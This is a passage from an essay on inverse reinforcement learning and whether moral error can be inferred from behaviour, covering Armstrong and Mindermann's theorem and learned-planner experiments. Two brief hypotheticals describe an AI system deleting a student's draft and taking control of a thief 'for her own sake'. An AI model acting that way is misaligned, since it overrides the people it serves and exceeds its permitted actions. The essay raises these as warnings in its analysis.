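Evans and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a probability for each possible state of the world, and the agent updates these by Bayes' rule on what she observes. In one version of Beth's trip, the Noodle Shop is closed and she may not know it, so she might have set out for noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. Her route suggests that she values noodles highly if she was confident that the shop was open, but if she wasn't, the route is equally likely whatever she thinks of noodles.

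The belief term can absorb a wrong act in this way too. Suppose Tom jokes about mothers to a colleague whose mother died yesterday. If he didn't know, he is about as likely to make the joke whether or not he cares about her grief. The model can therefore attribute the harm to his ignorance, but this isn't evidence that he is kind. Inferring that requires other evidence, such as whether he apologises or repeats the joke once he is told about the death.

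The beliefs in this model concern facts such as which shops are open. It has no state in which cruelty is acceptable, so it can't represent Victor as mistaken about whether his joke is wrong. (Whether a model could treat moral beliefs in the same way as factual ones is a separate question, which comes up again with the contented sadist.)

### Mistaken goals

Later papers covered other kinds of mistake. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modelled agents who plan only a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again. Their program could infer which gem an agent in a maze wanted even when she had wasted a key and could no longer reach the gem. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) extended this to unintended actions and to what they call mistaken goals, a term that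 sounds as if it would cover moral error.

They mean a mix-up. In one of their tasks, an agent spells a word by stacking lettered blocks, and an agent who wants to spell "pear" may briefly try to spell "paer" instead. At each step there is a small probability that the original goal turns into a scrambled version of itself, or that a scrambled goal turns back. The original goal is always one of five English words, and the model takes it as given.

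People watching these agents allowed for mix-ups. Once the agent had stacked "paer", participants saw that she meant "pear", while the Boltzmann model favoured words like "reap" because she could reach them in fewer moves. Across all 16 block sequences, the full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.86 with the average judgements of 27 participants. In the maze task, where Alanqary and colleagues left out mistaken goals, the correlation was 0.87 with 18 participants. The researchers chose the models' settings to maximise these correlations, although the full model also did well across most other settings they tried. Simpler models fitted slightly better on sequences where the agent's only mistake was a wrong move.

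Someone who wants to spell an insult and spells it correctly has made no mistake in this model, because the insult was her original goal. A modeller could add a rule that sometimes turns kind goals into cruel ones, but it would fit only brief confusion. The best-fitting probability of recovery is 0.2 per step, so a corrupted goal lasts five steps on average and has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty more. The rule would therefore explain Victor poorly, since he had a week to notice that he had the wrong goal.

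### A family of biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tried to cover many biases at once. They started from the Bellman update, the standard calculation for working out how good each situation is:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)·(r + γ·V(s′))

The value of a situation s is what the best available action would bring on average, counting the immediate reward r and the value of the next situation s′, discounted by γ. Each part of the formula can be altered to model a different kind of error. Replacing the maximum with a softer rule gives Boltzmann noise. Distorting the probabilities P gives optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control, while changing γ gives short-sightedness. Chan and colleagues also distorted the rewards to model people who feel losses more strongly than gains.

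The experimenters used simulated people because, with real ones, they would have had to assume something about bias to find out the true rewards. In small random environments, when the program knew the bias, every bias except the distortion of gains and losses had some strength at which the reward was easier to infer than from a perfectly rational person.

A driving simulation shows why. The driver wants to merge into a lane between two other cars, and the program has to infer which of four weights she puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the weight. But one who plans only three or five steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed, and the swerve reveals her preference.

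| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the true weight, so lower is better. The last column converts it back into a probability. At seven steps, the program did about as well as random guessing among the four weights.

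This strengthens the case for modelling biases when the aim is to describe what a person values. Chan and colleagues scored every inference against the simulated person's own reward, so a better model of a malicious driver would only recover her malice more accurately. Even their distortion of rewards only shrinks or exaggerates gains and losses, without turning one into the other. But the formula allows any function of the reward there, including one that reverses its sign. A modeller who used that function could explain Victor's choices as those of a kind man who acts on the reverse of his values.

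### When the assumed bias is the wrong one

Naming a bias helps only if people have something like it. Chan and colleagues found that when a simulated person had a systematic bias, assuming Boltzmann noise could do worse than ignoring the person's behavior and keeping the prior. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength was still better than assuming Boltzmann noise. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), however, finds that very mild errors in the assumed model, including errors in parameters such as the discount rate, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues did not see small model errors cause such large reward errors for the natural biases they simulated, so the effect depends heavily on the kind of error.

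In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give examples of these errors. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, a program that assumes she knew the opening hours infers that she wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting his passwords, the program infers that he likes resetting them.

Steinhardt and Evans's fullest example is a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. They compared a model that allows only for noise with one that also includes hyperbolic discounting. After six days of waiting, the noise-only model gave a very high probability that finishing mattered less to her than the effort it would take. When she finished on the final day, its estimate returned to about where it had started, because it could explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour. The model with discounting never gave a high probability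 that she didn't care, even after six days. If the task had been visiting a sick aunt, the noise-only model's estimate after six days would have implied that she was callous, when she was in fact procrastinating.

Assuming a bias that isn't there causes the opposite error. If a researcher sees only the moment when each man makes his joke, and assumes in advance that such jokes are temptations, the researcher will infer a reward that favours kindness for both Tom and Victor. Their behaviour before and after the dinner would distinguish them, but Steinhardt and Evans point out that such data are scarce. Researchers are more likely to have short snapshots of many people than a long record of one, and the long records that companies have mostly cover what people do online.

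Predictive accuracy may not reveal the mistake either. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work is right 99 per cent of the time, and a model that includes her real goal but gets some details wrong could easily do worse.

They also describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of circumstances, and they argue that standard IRL would not find his true values even with unlimited data of this kind. They mention the suggestion of giving more weight to choices people make after long thought or expert advice, on the assumption that such choices fit their values better. That might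 well separate Bob's addiction from his values, but it may not help with Victor, who has already thought about his joke for a week.

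## A bias term with no restrictions: the Armstrong–Mindermann theorem

Temptation and false belief can account for the joke that Tom makes on impulse, but not for the one that Victor rehearses for a week. A modeller would need a more flexible bias term to explain Victor's cruelty without giving him cruel values. Armstrong and Mindermann's general definition of a planner allows one because it puts no limits on the biases. The bias term can then absorb any virtue as easily as any moral error.

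### Unlimited data and the problem of mistakes

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, argues that data alone can't settle which bias term is right. To show this, he makes the task as easy as possible. He imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system only has to find some reasonable approximation of what she wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem, and thinks it is still wide open.

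Researchers usually judge a model by how well it predicts, and the table already predicts perfectly. But to do better than she does, the system needs a model of her mistakes to separate the parts of her conduct to keep from the parts to discard. Christiano writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair".

He also doubts that there is a principled way to find one. If researchers ask what the human brain is optimising, the answer is most likely something like reproductive success, which nobody wants the system to pursue. Simple error models have been good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but he doesn't expect them to be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

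### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a theorem about much the same situation. In their setting, a person moves through a world and has a finite number of possible actions in each state. A reward function R assigns every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. A planner p maps reward functions to policies, and p and R are compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π. The observer already knows the world and the whole of π, so watching her for longer would provide no new information.

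The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R. So her conduct rules out no reward function unless the researcher has first ruled out some planners. Assuming Boltzmann choice with a positive β does this, for example, by excluding every planner that systematically favours the worse option.

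A thief steals an unattended bag whenever she is alone with it and leaves it whenever someone is watching. All six explanations below produce this two-entry policy exactly.

| Explanation | Rewards when alone (take / leave) | Rewards when watched (take / leave) | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thief | 0.5 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Picks the best option |
| Reversed thief | −0.5 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Picks the worst option |
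| Saint | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | Picks the worst when alone, the best when watched |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Takes when alone and leaves when watched, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Picks the best immediate reward |
| Greedy, negated twice | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Picks the worst immediate reward |

Most people who saw a woman steal a bag would believe that she wants the bag and fears arrest. Her conduct also fits a reversed thief, who wants owners to keep their bags and would love to be caught, but always does what she values least. Armstrong and Mindermann construct such pairs by defining the negative of a planner p, which maps a reward R to conduct, as −p(R) = p(−R). Reversing both the planner and the reward then gives −p(−R) = p(R), so the conduct stays the same.

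Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three explanations degenerate because each only restates the policy. The indifferent planner ignores the reward, which is zero everywhere. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she was going to do anyway. The last row negates both the greedy planner and its reward.

In the saint's row, she always values leaving the bag, but her planning works against her whenever she is alone. An unrestricted bias term can therefore absorb the theft. With the same freedom, an honest woman can be modeled as a thief whose planning always defeats her. One reply to *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by Armstrong, gives a less contrived case. People who try heroin act as though they want it, so a system might infer that everyone wants heroin and use the bias term to explain the sensible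 choice not to try it as a mistake.

A system that tried to help the woman with the bags would act very differently depending on which row it chose. It would warn the ordinary thief about approaching witnesses, get the reversed thief arrested, and guard the bags for the saint. Armstrong and Mindermann put a lower bound on how much the system could lose by not knowing which row is right. A policy's regret is the difference between the value it achieves and the best achievable value. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. This is because its regrets on a reward function and on the exact opposite add up to the full difference between the best and worst outcomes, so at least one of them must be half of that or more.

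A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), where the paper appeared, pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound in 2017 for systems that receive a corrupted version of their reward. The reviewer thought the paper's main new contribution was its argument about simplicity.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often reject contrived theories without refuting them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory that tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Any observation that counted against this theory would also count against general relativity, but we can reject it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler theory. For the same reason, we could perhaps reject the hypothesis that the woman hopes to be arrested.

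Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a thing. Start with the simplest planner and reward that fit a person's conduct. A short extra instruction applies the planner to the reward and produces her policy. Another short instruction turns that policy into any of the degenerate pairs, for instance by writing "do this, whatever the reward" and adding a reward of zero. So if K is the complexity and c is the length of the extra instructions,

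K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c

Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, and reversing it again restores the original, so a pair and its reverse also differ in complexity by at most c. A prior that halves the probability for each extra bit could favour one over the other by at most a factor of 2^c. Later evidence would never change that factor, because both predict the same conduct.

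The argument needs a programming language in which these instructions are short. One could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and everything else is very long, but that would build the answer into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting a program's running time and requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but they argue that neither solves the problem.

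Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, given a reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are among the simplest and a reversed pair is about as simple as the original. They only conjecture that a sensible pair, one that matches human judgements about bias, is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they describe their arguments for this as mostly qualitative. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. It also has to settle questions on which people disagree. In one study, for example, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. And people have been thinking about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe for it.

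The conjecture could be false. The shortest way to describe a person's conduct might be to describe how her mind produces it, and that description might contain something like her values and her biases. The degenerate pairs would then have to include all of that description and add a little more, so a search for the shortest program would find the sensible pair first. The arguments above show that human biases are complicated, but a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one.

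This matters less for moral error than one might expect. The ordinary thief wants bags, fears arrest and plans well, while the saint wants owners to keep their bags and plans well in company but badly alone. Neither description is obviously longer, and neither is degenerate. Where simplicity does favour one description, it may favour the less flattering one. If a man gives to charity only when others can see him, it is simpler to suppose that he wants to be admired than that he wants to help but keeps forgetting to when alone.

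### Hume's gap and the missing assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of the is–ought problem, David Hume's point that statements about what is never imply what ought to be without a further assumption. In their version, behavior is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought".

A reward function can be called an "ought", even though what a thief values is a fact about her, because calling one of her acts a mistake implies that she ought to have acted differently by the standard of her own values. A record of what she did doesn't contain that judgement. The theorem is about inferring values from conduct, and even if we could infer the thief's values, we still wouldn't know whether they were right.

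The probabilities show where the missing assumption has to go. To judge how likely a person's policy is under a given reward, the observer averages over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Without a prior probability P(p) for each planner, the left-hand side is undefined. Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing a normative assumption. Armstrong's essay *Normative assumptions* defines this as any assumption that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs with the same policy. It can be a prior, or an extra update when the person does or says something in particular.

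His example is someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says she is happy with the sword or unhappy with the phone. An observer who assumes that expressions of regret are accurate can conclude that she values the sword more, but not that she is rational. She might want the sword, want to lie about wanting it, and fail completely at lying. The assumption also holds only some of the time, because people don't always say what they think of a present from a beloved but formal relative. Regret also doesn't show whether the values are good, since Victor could regret his own pity.

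Armstrong holds that a normative assumption is neither correct nor incorrect, because it is part of the definition of the person's reward. In his view, people can only ask whether they find the resulting definition good. One commenter replies that this seems to assume moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts. If there are moral facts, an assumption about what is good could be true, but the observer would still have to learn it from something other than the person's behaviour.

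### Anchors, nuts and a hand of poker

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just heard, even an irrelevant one. Almost everyone calls it a bias, and it is surprisingly hard to say why. In *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, Armstrong describes someone who would pay about $25 for a cordless keyboard, with random variation of around $5. If someone first asks her for the last two digits of her social security number, s, her price becomes

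¾ × 25 + ¼ × s

plus the same random variation. Over many trials with different digits, the average price comes to about $31.25. A model in which she values the keyboard at $25 and errs only at random becomes less and less probable as the trials add up. But two other models fit equally well. In one, she values the keyboard at $25 and has an anchoring bias. In the other, the formula above is what the keyboard is really worth to her, and her choices are merely noisy. The term in s has moved from the planner to the reward, so the two models are about equally complex.

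*Anchoring vs Taste* illustrates the same puzzle with a bar of chocolate. After watching a film in which a wheel stops at £0.01, a person will pay £1 for the bar, but if the wheel stops at £100, she will pay £3. In another film, someone bites into the bar, and the viewer will pay £1 if it has no nuts and £3 if it does. The prices follow the same pattern, but people regard the wheel's influence as a bias and the nuts' influence as a taste.

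Armstrong separates the preference from the bias by looking inside the person. He imagines that one part of her mind works out what matters and passes it to another part, which sets the price. The fact about nuts goes through this channel, while the number on the wheel affects the price without passing through it. If the observer assumes that only what goes through the channel reflects her values, her response to the nuts is a preference and her response to the wheel is a bias. He adds that one could build an agent with the opposite wiring that behaves identically but has a real preference about the wheel and a bias about nuts.

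People who hear about the effect also tend to agree that the number shouldn't have counted. But the verdict on anchoring can be disputed. Dean, Enke and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Points as Information*, derive a similar pattern for people who are unsure how much they value things and use reference points as evidence. If that describes the keyboard buyer, she may have had no settled price of $25 for the number to distort.

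Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example of how looking inside an agent can help. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens, and she has to call or fold. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win a big pot. The two aims are exact opposites here. She calls, which makes sense if she wants the money and judges Bob's hand by the odds, but equally if she wants him to win and has concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens.

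Her action can't distinguish these, but her reasoning might. If she calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, she seems to want the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below a half, she seems to want Bob. This is more information than her policy contains, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. It also isn't free of assumptions, because the observer has to know that a given process in her head really is an estimate of her chance of winning. (With a real Alice, people would just watch what she does on other evenings, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that they would already be making a great many normative assumptions in interpreting it.)

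A perfect view of the mind would settle less about moral error than one might hope. An observer who could follow the thief's reasoning might find that she checks for cameras, estimates what the bag is worth and plans her way out. This would be good evidence that she wants the bag and isn't a saint whose planning fails when she is alone, so the theft would again be explained by her reward and not by a bias.

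### Assuming that people are rational, or that they are good

Armstrong and Mindermann say that normative assumptions encode beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Different assumptions can favour different explanations of the same act. An observer may assume that people roughly pursue their aims, whatever those are, or that people roughly aim at what is good.

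The thief shows how differently they work. For simplicity, consider only the ordinary thief, the reversed thief and the saint, and give their rewards equal prior probability. Now assume that in each situation there is a 90 per cent chance that a person's planning serves her values and a 10 per cent chance that it defeats them. The weights are

Ordinary thief: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

Saint: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

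Reversed thief: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Dividing each by the total gives an 89 per cent probability that she is an ordinary thief and about a 10 per cent probability that she is a saint. Her wrong values end up in the reward because of the assumption about rationality.

We can now add the assumption that people mostly aim at the good by making the saint's reward 99 times as probable beforehand as each of the others. The saint's weight rises to 8.91, and the probability that the thief has the saint's reward rises to about 92 per cent. The most probable explanation of the theft is now a failure of planning, although nothing about the thief has changed. If she goes on stealing in the same way for years, the figure stays at 92 per cent, because all three explanations predict everything she does. By contrast, in the earlier model with only random noise, more kept wallets would eventually have outweighed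 any prior in favour of the honest reward.

The moral assumption has to be stronger when the wrongdoing is more varied. If stealing bags, picking pockets and breaking into cars each required its own independent failure of planning, the assumption about rationality would favour the ordinary thief by 729 (9³) to 1, and a factor of 99 would no longer be enough. But a modeller could avoid this by treating all three as one failure that occurs whenever she is alone.

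So the bias term will absorb wrong values only if the modeller assumes something about what is good. An assumption about rationality will assign lapses to that term, including wicked ones like Tom's joke, but it gives no grounds for treating the competent pursuit of bad aims as a mistake. A moral assumption is needed even if, as Kant held, acting wrongly is itself a failure of reason, so that the thief is irrational however well she plans. The modeller would still have to tell the system which acts are wrong.

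Prejudice can fall on either side of the line. A landlord might ask £100 a month more from applicants with foreign names. The name may affect his figure without his noticing, as the wheel affects the price of chocolate, in which case he would be ashamed to find out. Or he may charge foreigners more on purpose. One test is to offer to hide the names until he has set the rent. He has a reason to refuse if he means to discriminate, because he needs the names to do it, but no reason to care if he is unaware of the effect. Other failings have similar tests. For example, people usually try to undo a slip as soon as they notice it, while someone with an overconfident plan keeps to it until it goes wrong.

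Tests like these all rely on the landlord's own standards. They are useful for moving a prejudice he would disown into the bias term. But if he is proud of the prejudice, it passes every test for a genuine preference, just as a liking for nuts does. To treat his racism as a bias anyway, the modeller has to add the judgement that racism is wrong.

People constantly judge one another's rationality and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. But these shared assumptions seem to be mostly about rationality. For example, people who watch a skilled pickpocket infer that he wants to steal, rather than that he wants to give money away and keeps failing. People do sometimes say that a wrongdoer is good deep down, which is closer to the moral assumption, but they rarely agree about which wrongdoers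 this is true of.

The moral assumption could also lead a system to take control of people for the wrong reason. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that a system maximising an imperfectly rational person's reward would obtain more of that reward by overriding her decisions. If the system assumes that a thief has perfectly moral values, it will treat every theft as a mistake and have a reason to take control of her, supposedly for her own sake. Preventing theft may well be justified by the harm to its victims, but the system would be acting on the false assumption that she secretly wanted to be stopped.

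### How much the ambiguity matters in practice

Several readers of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the theorem, thought it made too much of far-fetched possibilities. One of them had picked up a knife in the kitchen that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He argued that this one observation was enough to dismiss the reversed rewards, under which he would have preferred to stab himself. With a few more natural constraints of this kind, the remaining uncertainty might not be much worse than what researchers already face when they don't know a person's whole policy.

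Armstrong answers that ruling out any particular reward is easy and takes at most one bit of information. But a great many others remain, and many of them are simpler than the sensible one. A researcher who keeps adding examples until only the right reward is left has in effect written it by hand. Armstrong isn't rejecting IRL, and says he wants to find a way round his own result. In *Normative assumptions need not be complex* he points out that a simple assumption can single out even a very complicated reward. Later researchers have tried to get round the theorem by learning people's biases from tasks where the goal is known.

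The objection seems right about the reversed and degenerate pairs. Researchers can exclude them by assuming that people are mostly competent, which almost nobody would dispute. But this assumption works because the man in the kitchen and everyone interpreting him already agree that he would rather not be stabbed. It doesn't help with the landlord who is proud of his prejudice. He is competent too, so the more consistently he acts on his prejudice, the more strongly the assumption implies that it is one of his values.

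## Learning the biases from tasks where the goal is known

The Armstrong–Mindermann theorem applies to an observer who knows everything a person does but nothing about what she wants. In practice, a researcher sometimes knows what a person is trying to do. If a chess player who wants to win keeps losing her queen, the losses are mistakes, and after enough games the researcher can learn what kind of mistakes she makes. Chess is then an anchor task, meaning a task where the researcher takes the reward as known and uses it to learn the person's biases. The researcher can then use what he has learned about her biases to infer her goals from what she does on other tasks.

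Ghosal and colleagues used known rewards to fit a single number, β. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Their method can absorb moral error as well as ordinary lapses, depending on what the researcher records as the goal.

### What the researcher has to assume

Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A model with only random noise can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A model with hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys long nights of writing, and a system that acted on this could delete his draft so he could enjoy writing it again. Because nobody has a complete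 list of human biases, Shah and colleagues proposed learning the planner from data.

Their planner takes a reward and a description of the surroundings as input. They assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar tasks, because otherwise nothing learned on one task would carry over to another. They call this assumption strong because people may use different rules of thumb in different areas of life. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah says that he couldn't define the assumption formally, because a planner that behaves differently in every situation is still technically one planner. The code implements it by using one neural network for every task and relying on the tendency of such networks to find simple solutions.

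This assumption still allows Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pairs, so Shah and colleagues must also either know what the person wanted on some of the tasks or assume that her choices are close to optimal for her goals.

### A planner that can run backwards

Value iteration is a standard method for finding the best route across a map. It repeatedly applies the Bellman update to every square until the values show which way to go from each one.

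A value iteration network is a neural network whose layers imitate these rounds. On a grid, where each move leads to a neighbouring square, a round computes a weighted sum of the neighbours' values for each move and then takes the best result. The network learns the weights from data. They represent where each move is likely to lead, so a network trained on an overconfident person's behaviour can learn her distorted view of the odds.

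The network is also differentiable, so a program can calculate how a slight change in any weight, or in the reward on any square, would change the predicted behavior. Training makes many such changes to bring the predictions closer to what the person did. The program learns a planner by changing only the weights, and it infers what the person wants by changing only the rewards.

The known-reward method uses these operations in sequence. It first holds the rewards of the anchor tasks fixed and adjusts the network's weights until the network reproduces the person's behavior on those tasks. It then freezes the weights and adjusts the rewards of the tasks where they are unknown until the network reproduces her behavior there too.

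The near-optimal method does not use tasks where the person's goal is known. The program generates random grids and rewards, computes the best behavior for each, and trains the network to copy it. It uses this optimal planner to infer an initial set of rewards from the person's actual behavior, then adjusts the network's weights and the rewards together to improve the fit. The planner can learn the person's biases in this last step, but because it started out optimal, it is unlikely to end up seeking the worst outcomes.

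### Twelve simulated people

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Moves sometimes sent the person sideways. One person planned optimally. Two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive like Alice and one sophisticated like Beth. An overconfident person walked close to the penalties because she underestimated the risk of slipping, while an underconfident one kept well away from them. A myopic person saw only nearby rewards. Six more planned in the same ways but chose their moves by the Boltzmann rule.

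Each method had 8,000 demonstrations. The known-reward method used 7,000 of them as anchors and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. To score an inferred reward, Shah and colleagues found the optimal plan for it and measured how much of the maximum true reward that plan earned. The table gives averages of their results, as percentages.

| Method | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
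|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Known-reward method | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Near-optimal method | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Near-optimal method without the optimal start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner in place of the network | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Over all twelve people, learning the planner worked better than assuming one when the program used the same kind of network throughout. But Shah and colleagues conclude that this gain is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a network, which only approximates good planning. For the optimal person, an exact planner earned 98.1 per cent, compared with 86.9 per cent for the known-reward method. For the other people without noise, learning their biases gained nothing on average over assuming that they planned optimally, whereas switching to the exact planner gained nine points.

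The result is the opposite for noisy people. When a person's only failing was Boltzmann noise, the exact planner earned 8.7 per cent and the known-reward method earned 91.4 per cent. So the conclusion holds only when the exact planner's assumptions are nearly right.

The version without the optimal start inferred useless rewards but predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and asked each method to predict the optimal person's next moves, this version was right 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 25.7 per cent for the exact planner, which had recovered her reward almost perfectly. High scores are difficult on this test because several moves are often equally good. A researcher who chose between these two methods by their predictions would have picked the one that inferred useless rewards.

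Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. He and his colleagues suggest that the near-optimal method kept up because most of the simulated people were close to optimal. The test was also fairly forgiving, since the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward.

### How far a small error can spread

A learned planner is always slightly wrong, so the method's value depends on how much a small error in the planner can distort the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues give a worst case for actions that vary continuously, such as throttle settings. For any dataset and any assumed model, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value. They do this by changing how likely she is to choose the exact throttle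 settings that appear in the data. They doubt that real people differ from a model in such a targeted way.

They also tested this with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The program had to infer the pad's position. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred position became more accurate as the researchers mixed more of the players' actual behaviour into the assumed model, and no small error in the model produced a very large error in the reward.

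*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* criticises Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the squared distance between two rewards. Multiplying a reward and its exact opposite by a tiny number makes the distance between them tiny, even though they still rank policies in opposite orders. When the paper compares rankings instead, it finds that a wrong value of β does no harm to the Boltzmann model. But it also warns that an arbitrarily small mistake in the discount rate or the assumed effects of actions can lead to a reward almost unrelated to the true one.

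The weights of a value iteration network represent those effects, so the result is discouraging for learned planners. However, it describes a worst case among all possible rewards, and the paper suggests that considering a narrower range of rewards might avoid some of the trouble.

### What the labels decide

In the grids, the known rewards were the ones the simulated people had. When the anchors are moral choices, the researcher has to decide what to record as the reward.

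Suppose Ruth will walk up to 60 minutes to return a wallet containing £50 to someone from her own town, but only 15 minutes to return one to a foreigner. She does this because, on reflection, she thinks a foreigner's loss matters a quarter as much. She also forgets one wallet in ten, whoever owns it. A researcher wants to learn her planner from what she does with wallets and then use it to infer the value of returning lost phones. Ruth will walk up to 40 minutes to return a local's phone and up to 10 to return a foreigner's.

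The researcher labels each wallet with the value of returning it, measured in minutes of walking. If the labels record what Ruth wanted, they are 60 for a local's wallet and 15 for a foreigner's. The planner learns that she walks as far as the return is worth to her, unless she forgets. When the researcher runs the planner backwards on the phones, it gives a value of 40 minutes for returning a local's phone and 10 for a foreigner's. The planner accounts for her forgetfulness, but the inferred reward still contains her prejudice.

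The labels could instead record what was right, which we can take to be 60 minutes for everyone. Ruth gives up after 15 minutes when the owner is foreign, so the planner learns that she acts on only a quarter of the true value in those cases. From her 10-minute limit for a foreigner's phone, it then infers a value of 40 minutes.

| | Local owner | Foreign owner |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest Ruth walks with a wallet | 60 | 15 |
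| Farthest Ruth walks with a phone | 40 | 10 |
| Wallet labels that record what Ruth wanted | 60 | 15 |
| Value of returning a phone, inferred from those labels | 40 | 10 |
| Wallet labels that record what was right | 60 | 60 |
| Value of returning a phone, inferred from those labels | 40 | 40 |

The method and Ruth's conduct are the same in both cases, so whether the planner absorbs her prejudice depends only on the labels. With the moral labels, the planner describes how her conduct departs from what is right, rather than how she pursues her own aims. The reward is then an estimate of what is right, and Ruth would reject that estimate.

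This correction works because Ruth's prejudice only reduces the value she puts on returning something. She would still walk further to return a foreigner's passport than his umbrella, so her behaviour towards foreigners contains information about what they are owed. The finder who keeps every immigrant's wallet on principle would keep it whether returning it was worth a minute of her time or a day. A planner trained on moral labels could also absorb this finder's prejudice, but her treatment of immigrants would then contain no information about what they are owed, so the reward in those cases would come from the researcher's prior.

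### The cost of moral labels

Someone has to know the right answers for the anchors, and any error in the labels carries over into the estimates. If the person who labels the wallets thinks a foreigner's wallet is worth a 30-minute walk, the planner learns that Ruth acts on half the true value and estimates 20 minutes for a foreigner's phone. If that person shares Ruth's opinion, the method does not correct her error.

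It is easier to find out what people want than what is right, because an experimenter can sometimes supply the goal but can't decide what is right. Filan mentions an experimental design from economics in which researchers pay participants in lottery tickets. Two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning as one, so they should be worth exactly twice as much to anyone who wants the prize.

Researchers can also create something like an anchor by intervening. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of paying out. If she fails to notice half of all wins, an option that pays 80 per cent of the time looks to her like one that pays 40 per cent. She then chooses exactly as an unbiased person facing the lower odds would, so an observer who sees only her choices can only guess whether she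 is biased.

Confirmation bias can be easier to detect, because it depends on what a person already believes. If the observer makes an option she trusts fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will eventually abandon it, while someone who discounts bad news will probably stay with it. The observer can judge her choices against the known fact that the option paid nothing. But the test measures only how she learns about payoffs, and it would give the same result whether she meant to spend her winnings on medicine or on revenge.

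Moral error also has to take the same form on the new tasks. Suppose that in an emergency Ruth would walk 30 minutes to fetch help for anyone, local or foreign. If the planner has learned that she acts on only a quarter of the true value of helping a foreigner, it will infer that helping an injured foreigner is worth 120 minutes, four times as much as helping a local. If she is more prejudiced about jobs than about lost property, the planner will correct too little. Shah and colleagues worry that ordinary biases vary between domains, and moral errors seem at least as likely to vary. The researcher could check whether Ruth's errors do only by labelling some of the new tasks as well.

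The number of labels needed depends on how flexible the planner is. A value iteration network with 7,000 anchors is very flexible, whereas Ruth's error is a single factor of a quarter, which a researcher could estimate from a few wallets. But the researcher would first have to suspect that her error took that form.

### Assuming that people nearly do right

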